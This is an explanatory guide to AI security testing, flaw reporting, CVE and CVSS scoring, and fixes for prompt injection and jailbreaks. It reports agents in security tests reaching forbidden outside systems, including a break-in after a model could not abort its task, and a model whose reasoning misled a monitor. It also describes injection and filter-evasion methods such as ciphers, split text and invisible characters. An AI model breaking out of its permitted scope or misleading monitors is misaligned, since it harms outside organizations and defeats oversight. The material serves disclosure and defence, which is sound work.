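Security tests are hard to monitor because the agent is supposed to attack things, which constantly sets off ordinary monitoring software. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

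Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A simpler alarm that goes off whenever an agent contacts an address outside the list would not depend on the agent's explanation, and most legitimate attacks inside the exercise would not trigger it.

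The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions another method from the October document, in which testers can place canaries (decoys that no agent should touch) to learn when an agent has left its permitted area. According to Diario TI, human supervision was decisive in stopping the most dangerous actions in the AI Security Institute's tests.

### A way to stop

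A monitoring alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. The staff on duty traced the activity to the agents but decided that the test did not need to stop. In late May, another team had seen agents getting forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related incident in July did not understand how significant this was.

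OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because staff know in advance what to do when they are unsure. Under the October practices, testers should also check their monitors, network limits and shutdown controls before restarting an agent.

The agent also needs a way to stop. On the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. In Anthropic's fourth case, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A tester should give the agent a permitted way to report that a task is impossible, and should not score that report lower than cheating.

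Stopping a test can be disruptive. Reuters reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. A researcher running one agent on a laptop can stop with less disruption by setting a time limit and staying close enough to disconnect the machine.

### Telling the people affected

Anthropic began its review on July 23, found the three incidents by the next day and contacted the affected organizations on July 27. The first two it reached had not noticed anything, so a tester can't wait for complaints before looking for such incidents.

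A researcher needs to know which runs went wrong so that she can warn the right people. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that had internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a test's environment can be faulty even when its written scope is correct, and suggests that contracts let customers find out later whether a faulty setup affected their runs. A researcher working alone would need to save the network settings and the agent's complete log with each result to be able to check this later.

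When she writes to the affected organization, she should also begin with its own losses. Irregular's account stressed that it had no evidence that its customers' systems had been breached. A professor told The Record that this was probably true but could mislead, because "customers" meant the AI developers, not the outside companies their models had attacked.

The October practices also concentrate on the organizations that run agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that the practices leave outside victims exposed, and says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. The complaint is fair, though Mitiga sells security services to potential victims. An organization that never agreed to a test has no reason to look for traces of it, and it can't change the stolen passwords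 until somebody tells it what the agent took.

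## How is a finding reported and graded?

A vendor's security team has to work out which reports are genuine and which to deal with first, a process called triage. The team can't do this well if a report leaves out the version the researcher tested, or if she sent it to a company that doesn't control the faulty part.

### What goes into a report

Suppose a researcher has tested an email agent with two accounts that the vendor supplied, and has got it to pass on an invented invoice. Her report might look like this:

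| Field | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Summary | A stranger's email can make the agent forward an invoice to that stranger. |
| System | The agent's version, the model's name and version, and how she reached them (the vendor's website, from Britain) |
| Time | The date and time of each test |
| Conditions | Default settings, under which the agent forwards mail without asking the user |
| Reproduction | Setup, steps and test files, sent through the vendor's private channel |
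| Frequency | 34 successes in 200 runs, and none in 200 runs without the hidden instruction |
| Effect | The invoice from account A arrived in account B. |
| Policy broken | The product's manual promises that the agent sends mail only when the user asks. |
| Others affected | The model belongs to another developer. She has not tested other products that use it. |
| Disclosure | She has told nobody else, and hopes to publish after a fix. |
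| Suggested fix | Ask the user before forwarding anything to a new address. |

Many researchers give too little detail in the system field. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers said they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the user's location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people can use it on its website, through its API or inside other companies' products. Yet most reporting forms either ask only for the model's name or provide a single open box for everything else.

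The frequency field in a flaw report matters whenever the flaw is in a model's output. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that researchers include statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad result.

The researcher should also volunteer her disclosure plans. Teams that receive reports told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's had a field for this.

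Some evidence doesn't belong in a report. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, possessing or sending the proof may be a crime. The researcher should not save or attach such an image, and should report the finding to the authority that handles this material. Few reporting forms include this warning.

A researcher can hold back some evidence until a vendor asks for it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that can reveal the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of network data. The researchers sent technical descriptions to 28 model providers but gave demonstrations only on request, which left fewer copies of the demonstration in circulation.

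### Who should receive it

If the flaw is in a shared library, its maintainers should hear about it first, because their patch will protect every product that includes the library. But small projects often have no private way to prepare a patch. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, suggests asking for help from a company such as Red Hat, which sells an operating system built from open-source software. Such companies employ many contributors to important projects, who can write a patch before the flaw becomes public.

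It is harder to tell who should receive a report about a flaw in a model that many products use. If the model developer's rules allow it, the researcher can repeat her test on the model outside the product. If the model still follows the hidden instruction, both the developer and the product's vendor need the report. If it doesn't, something in the product probably contributes to the flaw, and she should start with the vendor. If she is unsure, she can send both companies the same report and tell each that the other has it.

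A researcher who finds a flaw in many vendors' models may have to file dozens of reports. Boucher and a colleague had to do this for flaws in text handling. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers, describes the process. One vendor wanted reports through its own web form, another used a bounty platform, others preferred email, and the maintainers of some operating systems used an encrypted mailing list.

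A coordinator such as CERT/CC can take on much of this work, but the researcher may lose bounty payments by using one. As far as Boucher could find, no major company paid bounties for vulnerabilities reported through CERT/CC. A researcher who wants to be paid will therefore report separately to each company with a bounty program, and the companies without one may never hear about the flaw. Boucher wants bounty programs to reward coordinated reports too.

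Confidentiality agreements can also hinder reporting to other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed jailbreak programs leave a researcher unsure whether she may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. She should settle this in writing before she submits anything, because the first company can refuse permission afterwards.

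### From three proposals to FLARE-AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed bringing the reporting practices of software security to AI. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Longpre said that people who found a flaw either emailed the developer and never heard about it again, or shamed the company on social media, and that neither approach ensured a fix.

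The paper had three main proposals:

- Researchers would submit standardized flaw reports, with most of the fields in the example above and tags to help recipients set priorities.
- Developers would offer safe harbors and run programs that accept a broad range of flaws. Longpre and Appel add that a researcher should be able to stay anonymous while still discussing the flaw with the developer, which a plain email address doesn't allow.
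- A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to everyone affected, from data suppliers to app developers, and set the date for telling the public.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) explains how a center could use the tags. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency might subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

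FLARE-AI, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, puts parts of this into practice. Its designers compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Some of the security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found.

The 12 systems had little in common. Their forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organizations. Here are five of them, with FLARE-AI for comparison:

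| Reporting system | Whose systems it covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Anyone's | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Anyone's | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI | Anyone's | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone's | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

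Recipients want a report to have more fields than reporters want to fill in. FLARE-AI's designers tried to satisfy both groups by starting with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question ends the ordinary report and brings up advice on which authority to contact. The other two answers determine which later questions appear, so someone reporting an accident doesn't have to answer questions about attackers.

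The finished report is a file that both people and software can read. The researcher can download it, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy. She can also have it sent to any of several dozen developers, agencies, coordinators and databases, some through direct connections to their systems and others by email. If she names a model, the software adds recipients it classifies as relevant.

She should check that list before sending, because it can include incident databases that publish what they receive. A report about a chatbot's bad medical advice may belong in such a database immediately, but a report about an unfixed vulnerability does not.

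FLARE-AI doesn't replace the proposed center. It keeps no reports, so attackers can't steal a central store of unfixed flaws from it, but it also can't follow up with an unresponsive vendor or negotiate a publication date. CERT/CC can do both for the cases it accepts. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### How vendors answered two reports

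Boucher reported much the same trick to two groups of vendors, which allows an unusual comparison. The trick uses invisible characters, look-alike letters and hidden controls that change the order in which letters appear, so that text looks normal to a person but a computer reads something different. Boucher used it to get hate speech past automatic filters and to make translation software mistranslate. In a second attack, called Trojan Source, he used it to make program code look harmless to a human reviewer.

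According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers reported their finding to four suppliers of large language-processing systems and nineteen suppliers of programming tools. Many of the tool suppliers acted. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, added warnings, and so did the developers of the programming language Rust. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug" because its Java team doesn't make tools for reviewing code.

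More than two years later, the suppliers of the language systems had changed almost nothing. Only Google seemed to have made a fix, which made Google Translate resistant to two of the tricks but not to the hidden controls.

Boucher suggests several reasons, including the cost of retraining a large model and the temptation for security staff and machine learning staff to leave the problem to each other. But some of the difference may also come from how he reported the flaws. He notified people he could reach at the AI suppliers because he didn't expect bounty programs to accept machine learning flaws. For Trojan Source, he used formal channels and obtained CVE identifiers, and he noticed that vendors were more attentive once he included the identifiers in his messages.

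The *Whisper Leak* researchers had more success with AI companies. They notified the 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by the end of August, and Mistral AI followed in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never answered despite repeated messages.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was among the quickest to fix that leak, yet two months later it sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report of a universal jailbreak. A leak of private conversations is a familiar security problem, and the company excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program, which may explain the difference. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect a legal motive too, since a written record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone sue it. That would give any developer a reason to stay silent, but they have no direct evidence that it influenced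 this one.

### Who assigns a CVE identifier

The CVE Program authorizes many organizations to assign identifiers, including vendors, open-source foundations, bounty companies, coordinators and research groups. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, each of these numbering authorities covers a defined set of products or vulnerabilities. The authority whose scope fits best, usually the product's vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier.

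A researcher should check whether the vendor is a numbering authority and, if so, ask it first for an identifier. A vendor loses its right to be asked first if researchers must accept terms that restrict assigning and publishing identifiers before they can ask. If a vendor accepts reports only under a strict confidentiality agreement, for example, the researcher may be able to go to another authority instead.

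If the vendor isn't an authority, the request goes to MITRE, the nonprofit that acts as the authority of last resort. MITRE prefers the vendor to make the request but will accept one from the researcher if the vendor refuses or can't be reached. The wait varies. Boucher got two identifiers on the day he asked in 2021, while Cyera's request for the Ollama memory leak was pending for months.

An identifier doesn't mean that a flaw is serious. Boucher had the impression that MITRE did not judge whether his findings were vulnerabilities at all. MITRE now says it checks that a researcher's claim is unique and valid under the rules.

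The program's definition of a vulnerability applies to AI products as it does to others. Several of the general rules are useful for judging AI flaws, although the readings in the right-hand column are interpretations:

| Rule for numbering authorities | Likely result for an AI flaw |
|---|---|
| Behavior with no security impact should not count. | No identifier for a chatbot's false or offensive answer |
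| Getting past a detection method that is inherently imperfect should not count, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or contains a specific vulnerability. | Usually none for a jailbreak that slips past a content filter |
| Insecure default settings should count, but authorities may make an exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known. | Possibly one for a model server that comes without a login |
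| A product that somebody has altered to make it malicious may count. | Possibly one for a model with poisoned weights |

Minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the program, describe a draft playbook from its AI working group with more specific guidance on when AI flaws should get identifiers. The draft covers prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. Like NVIDIA, the group thinks most of the problems are in applications rather than in the models themselves.

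Some prompt injections already get identifiers when they affect a particular product. Luxembourg's incident response center, CIRCL, runs a copy of the *Common Weakness Enumeration* catalog, and in November 2026 that copy listed 29 vulnerabilities under prompt injection. One recent entry is for a chat assistant that could reveal its hidden instructions to a logged-in user. The number with identifiers is probably higher, because authorities can file a prompt injection under its result, such as command injection.

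### The Ray dispute

The hardest cases involve products that are dangerous by design. Ray, an open-source program from the company Anyscale, spreads AI work across many machines. It is meant to run code that users send it, and the versions listed under CVE-2023-48022 did not require a login, so anyone who could reach a Ray server over the network could run code on it.

Anyscale rejected the report, arguing that, according to its documentation, Ray should be used only inside a strictly controlled network. The catalog entry records this position and is therefore labeled "disputed".

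In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray servers since at least September 2023, stealing passwords and access keys and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo also argued that the "disputed" label had made things worse, because many security scanners did not warn about entries marked that way. Anyscale released a tool that lets owners check whether their servers are exposed, and Ray's developers later added an optional login.

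Anyscale reasonably argued that running users' code is not a flaw in a program designed to do so, and the documentation did contain a warning. But the people whose servers the attackers took over had either not read the warning or made a mistake, and it did not help them that the label made scanners less likely to flag the problem.

The current CVE rules might not prevent a similar dispute. Under them, numbering authorities should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but they may still excuse a default that is well documented and widely known, and people could disagree about how widely Ray's was known. Authorities should also accept a vendor's statement that its product has a vulnerability, but no similar rule applies to a vendor's denial.

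If a researcher expects the vendor to say that a behavior is intended, she can show what a fresh installation does, quote the documentation, and give evidence that people run the product in the unsafe way. She can also ask for a safer default without insisting that the vendor call the old one a vulnerability. The vendor may find that easier to agree to, and users get the same protection.

### How to calculate a 9.1

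Vendors and numbering authorities often rate severity with CVSS, which turns a few judgments about a vulnerability into a score from 0 to 10. An analyst writes these judgments as a short code called a vector. Consider a memory leak like the one in Ollama, and suppose that an analyst gives it the vector AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:H. In version 3.1 of CVSS, these ratings have the following values:

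| Input | Rating | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Over a network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged: the damage stays within one security boundary | Determines the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High impact | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | No impact | 0 |
| Availability (A) | High impact | 0.56 |

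The first four values measure how easy the attack is, and the last three measure the damage:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56)] ≈ 5.18

The sum is about 9.06. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 9.1, which counts as critical.

A single judgment can change the score substantially. Reading outside the permitted memory can crash a server, which would justify the high rating for availability. If the researcher saw only a leak and no crash, the impact falls to about 3.60 and the score to 7.5, which is high but not critical. A researcher who proposes a score should include the vector so that the vendor can see which judgment to question.

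Several of these inputs are hard to apply to prompt injection. The email agent, for example, forwarded the invoice in 17% of runs. Attack complexity is supposed to be high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and whether the model follows the injected instruction is such a condition. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends twenty emails has about a 98% chance of at least one success, which makes the attack look easy.

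User interaction is just as unclear, because the victim never clicks on anything suspicious but may have asked the agent to summarize his inbox. Privileges are also confusing, since the attacker has no account but the agent he manipulates has all of the user's permissions. To rate scope, analysts need to know where one security boundary ends and the next begins, and people may disagree about whether a model and its tools are on the same side.

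Suppose two analysts agree that the invoice example involves a serious loss of confidentiality and no other harm. They can still reach different scores without either making an obvious mistake. One rates the complexity as low and sees no user interaction, which gives 7.5. The other rates the complexity as high and counts the request for a summary as user interaction, which gives 5.3.

The impact ratings are also meaningless for the model alone, because the damage depends on what the product lets the model access. A base score can therefore describe a particular product in its usual configuration, but not a model that developers build into thousands of products. CVSS lets each deployer adjust the score for its own circumstances. Version 4.0 also separates passive user interaction from active, which helps in scoring the request for a summary, but it has no input for an attack's success rate,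 such as 17%.

### Scales made for AI

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The 2025 draft was for agents. An analyst starts with the CVSS score, then calculates a second score, also out of 10, from features such as autonomy, memory and tool use. The final score is the average of the two, adjusted for whether attackers are already using the vulnerability.

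This method encourages analysts to consider what an agent can do, but averaging can lower the score of a severe vulnerability. If a vulnerability scores 9.1 on CVSS and affects a simple agent that scores only 3 for its features, the average is about 6.1. An attacker could still take the same data, so a vendor should not treat the lower score as a reason to wait. Disagreements about the CVSS inputs also carry over to the final score, although averaging halves their effect.

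The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework grades jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic published it in 2026 after working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, following the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5. CVSS is of little use for grading these jailbreaks, because the harm falls on people outside the system and the model's own data may be safe. OWASP's method is the more natural choice for a hijacked email agent. Neither is designed for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon.

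Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the framework but object that developers still grade the jailbreaks in their own products, often by rules that outsiders can't see. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, has found that developers listen but dispute the severity of its findings. Piao and colleagues note that earlier studies found the same complaint among bounty hunters working on ordinary software.

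Researchers have their own reason to exaggerate severity, since bounties and publicity often depend on it. The developer may also know things they don't, such as how many customers use the affected feature. But conventional software vendors also grade their own vulnerabilities, and anyone can recalculate those scores from the published vectors. If the developer keeps its grading rules secret, outsiders can't identify which judgment they disagree with.

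Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rules detailed enough for an expert to apply, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the developer would publish how often this happened. Publishing the rules seems the most urgent step, because an appeal would achieve little without them.

### Reports written by AI

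AI tools can now find vulnerabilities and write the reports, but many of those reports are poor. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on the subject, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Participants described a sharp rise in their workload, along with duplicate reports, false alarms and vulnerabilities that a model had made up. Some said that AI had helped them, for instance by drafting better reports and catalog entries.

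This is good evidence that the people who handle reports are under strain, but weaker evidence of how much AI has added, because those with the worst problems had the most reason to attend. One speaker, Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security, found signs of recent growth in the number of vulnerabilities that the numbering authorities publish, but he warned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. His colleague Jerry Gamblin pointed out that the vulnerability catalog also grows because more organizations now contribute to it. The catalog also leaves out the bad reports that maintainers reject, which still take up their time.

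Stig Palmquist, who spoke for a network of open-source maintainers, said that AI-generated reports can be so long that even genuine findings are hard to assess. He asked for only the detail a maintainer needs to understand and reproduce the problem, preferably with a proof of concept, a test and a proposed patch. Duplicate reports also waste time. Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom described organizations that receive outside reports of a vulnerability months after finding it themselves.

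The CVE Program is testing stricter rules for the companies that may produce the most findings. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have temporary authority to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models find in certain software. Under the program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which initially runs for six months, these companies must have a person validate each finding and must provide reproducible evidence. They must also check for duplicates and, where feasible, propose a fix. If the product's vendor isn't a numbering authority, the company must wait 72 hours so that the vendor can choose one.

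Under one of the pilot's rules, the companies should not assign an identifier to a flaw that an attacker can reach only in an installation the vendor doesn't support. This would exclude many trivial findings, but read literally, it could also have kept Ray out of the catalog, since Anyscale didn't support putting Ray on an open network. People did so, and attackers used their servers. How people install a product is a better guide to whether a flaw should get an identifier than what the vendor supports.

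An independent researcher who uses AI tools should meet at least the pilot's standard of evidence. Before she sends a report, she should run the proof of concept herself on a clean copy of the latest version and confirm that an attacker's input can reach the flaw in a realistic installation. She should also search the project's public bug reports for the same problem. If the tools have produced a patch, she should test that the patch stops the attack and doesn't break anything else.

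She also has to understand the finding well enough to answer the maintainers' questions without passing them back to the model. If she can't, she should study it further or find someone who can help. Otherwise the maintainers will have to do that work, and in a small project they may be volunteers with other reports waiting.

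## How does a finding become a fix?

Maintainers can usually fix ordinary software by changing the faulty code, but a model has no faulty line of code to change, so its developers tend to combine several partial fixes.

### From the root cause to a release

A researcher's report often describes a symptom, and the maintainers have to find the root cause, the mistake that makes the symptom possible. In the Ollama memory leak, for example, the developers added the missing check on the file's real length. If they had only refused files with very large tensors, an attacker might have used a smaller one.

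The maintainers then look for the same mistake elsewhere, a step called variant analysis. They can start with other code that reads the same kind of file, then check any code with the same author or origin as the faulty part. The search may have to extend to other companies' products, as it did with ShadowMQ.

A regression test is an automatic check that fails if the old mistake comes back. For the hypothetical model-loading library, the test could load a tiny, harmless file whose header contains two figures that disagree, and pass if the library rejects it. The maintainers should first confirm that the test fails on the old version, because a test that passes on both versions isn't testing the repair. In an open-source project, they should also keep the test private until the fix is released, since an attacker could use it to find the flaw.

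The release should include patches for any older versions the maintainers still support, and a notice that it is a security update. Without that notice, owners have little reason to install it quickly.

### Patches nobody has installed

A patch protects a server only once the server is running the new code. Until then, releasing the patch may put the server's owner in more danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what the maintainers changed.

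Wang and colleagues found that nearly half of the public services had a known, remotely exploitable vulnerability, but their count is a snapshot and doesn't show how long each service had been out of date. The Ollama case gives some idea of how a delay builds up. About ten weeks passed between the date in the catalog record and Cyera's public advisory.

Even a well-informed owner may be slow to install a patch. The faulty library may be part of an inference server inside a packaged system that the owner has tested with its own model. Somebody has to rebuild and retest each layer, and restarting the server interrupts service for its users. If the patch only adds an optional setting, like the login that Ray's developers introduced, the owner also has to turn it on.

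Maintainers who run an update service can track how many owners have installed the fix by counting the copies of each version that contact it. Researchers can sometimes check a public server by reading the version number it displays, without trying the flaw. If few owners have updated after a month, it makes sense to repeat the warning and to ask hosting companies or national response teams to pass it on.

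A company that runs its own product online can skip most of this. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent chain within one business day, and its customers had nothing to install.

### Further training

Retraining changes a model's weights to make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. Anthropic shows its models prompt injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards them for recognizing and refusing the malicious instructions.

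OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar process for the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. OpenAI trained another model to attack the agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator returns what the agent would do and the private reasoning behind it. The attacking model uses this to improve the injection over several rounds. In one attack it found, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks that worked and released it to every Atlas user.

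In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a stronger attacking model that trains alongside the models defending against it, so each has to keep up with the other. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, while people succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections.

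That is an impressive figure for the attacks OpenAI trained against. Progress looks less even on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which tests indirect injections, the kind hidden in material that a model reads. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results from Anthropic:

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that GPT-Red discovered ("Fake Chain-of-Thought") | GPT-5.1: over 95% | GPT-5.6 Sol: under 10% |
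| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

The first row is OpenAI's own result, as Help Net Security reported it. The two companies measured different things, and Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its own model did best. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved on its predecessor in the Gray Swan test, which suggests that resistance to one family of attacks doesn't reliably carry over to another.

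Training on this scale is expensive. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest training jobs of this type. Retraining can also change a model's behavior unintentionally. OpenAI found no loss of capability and no increase in needless refusals, but other models have had mixed results. Claude Haiku 5.5 resists injection better than earlier Haiku models and refuses fewer harmless requests. But it did worse in long conversations about weapons when developers used it without a system prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). A vendor that retrains a model to fix one flaw therefore has to repeat its other safety tests.

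### Filters on input and output

A filter leaves the model as it is and checks the text going in or coming out, usually with a smaller model called a classifier. Anthropic tested its browser agents in November 2025 against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Without safeguards | With the old safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
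|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards, which include better classifiers and a better response to detected attacks, made more difference than the choice of model. The old safeguards made very little difference, so a vendor's statement that it has "added a filter" is not very informative without numbers. Anthropic itself describes a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk.

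Filters are a fast fix because a developer can make one stricter without retraining the main model, then relax it later. But they can also block people with legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that its classifiers will block some harmless or borderline uses out of caution. The next version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the protection is as strong as before, as Anthropic says, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

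Attackers can disguise text so that a filter misses it but the model still understands it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers got past early classifiers with ciphers, harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces, and false claims that a person had already reviewed the material. One universal jailbreak encoded whole conversations in a way the filters didn't detect. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, because a patch for that one encoding would have left similar encodings undetected.

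### Permissions, approval and withdrawal

Narrower permissions limit what an attacker gains from a hijacked agent. Hayum and colleagues point out that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks, depending on what each is allowed to do. An agent with read-only access to files can't delete them, even if the model misbehaves.

When Anthropic introduced its browser agent in August 2025, it blocked whole categories of websites, including financial services. Anthropic reported that this and other measures cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2% in the mode where the agent acts without asking permission. The software developer Simon Willison called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to release such an agent without completely reliable protection (Willison, 2025). He seems right about an agent with access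 to somebody's email, since about one attack in nine still succeeded.

Restrictions also make an agent less useful, since one that can't open a bank's website can't pay a bill there. And they fail when the permitted actions are enough for an attack. A developer might set an agent's steps in advance, so that a malicious document can't add new ones. But if one step is to send a report to the address in the document, an attacker can still get the report by changing the address.

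Human approval lets a person check the model's decision before it takes effect. Anthropic's browser agent asks by default before it publishes something, makes a purchase or shares personal data. Answering these requests takes time and attention, and the user may stop reading them after the first twenty. Hayum and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, which limits the number of requests. Each request also has to show the details that matter, because "Send email?" is not much help if the attacker has changed the recipient. The model must not be able to turn the requests off, as the agent builder could in AgentForger.

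Withdrawing a feature is the surest way to block one route of attack, but everyone who used the feature loses it, and the fix fails if another feature allows the same attack. OpenAI fixed AgentForger this way on a small scale, by removing only the part of the link that carried instructions.

### Weights that are already public

All of these repairs are easier when the developer runs the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and the company can't delete or change it. It can publish a corrected model, but people have to choose to download it, and they may prefer the old one because their products depend on it. Others may have trained their own versions from the original weights. Those versions can inherit the flaw, and the company may not know they exist.

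A developer can supply a filter with the model's weights, but whoever runs the model can remove it. An honest deployer will probably keep the filter and install updates, so a corrected version still helps that deployer's users. It does little to stop someone who wants dangerous material and already has a copy of the model that will produce it.

A researcher who finds a flaw in an open model should report it to the large companies that host the model as well as to its developer. The hosts can add filters and restrict tools now, even if a retrained version is months away. Testing before release matters more for open models, because at that point the developer still has the only copy.

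### The AI Security Institute and OpenAI

The AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers access to unreleased safeguards, less restricted models and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also set up special configurations when their results showed that one part of the system needed a closer look. The two teams met about once a week. The institute looked for ways around the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again.

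More than a dozen reports from the institute led OpenAI to correct the product's configuration, retrain classifiers, and fix errors in how it had implemented its policies.

OpenAI also kept a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found by hand and with automated tools, and tested its monitoring system against them as it made improvements. This is close to a regression test for a model. Such a test has to run each attack many times and compare the success rate with a limit, because a single pass or failure is weak evidence.

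The institute concluded that the complete system had become substantially stronger, but OpenAI published no success rates from before and after. The number of reports doesn't measure the improvement, since a dozen minor vulnerabilities could matter less than one serious one.

Companies can also withhold this kind of access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the institute did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. It could still have found flaws afterwards, but customers would already have been using the model. The institute did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release.

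### What a clean retest proves

Suppose the vendor of the email agent says it has fixed the flaw that made the agent forward invoices. The attack used to work in 34 of 200 runs, or 17%. The researcher tries it 20 times on the new version, and it fails every time.

If the rate were still 17%, she would see 20 failures in a row only about 2% of the time, so something has almost certainly improved. But she can't conclude that the rate is now zero. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, she can ask which value of p would give n failures in a row just 5% of the time:

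(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Tries without a success | Approximate upper limit (3/n) | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
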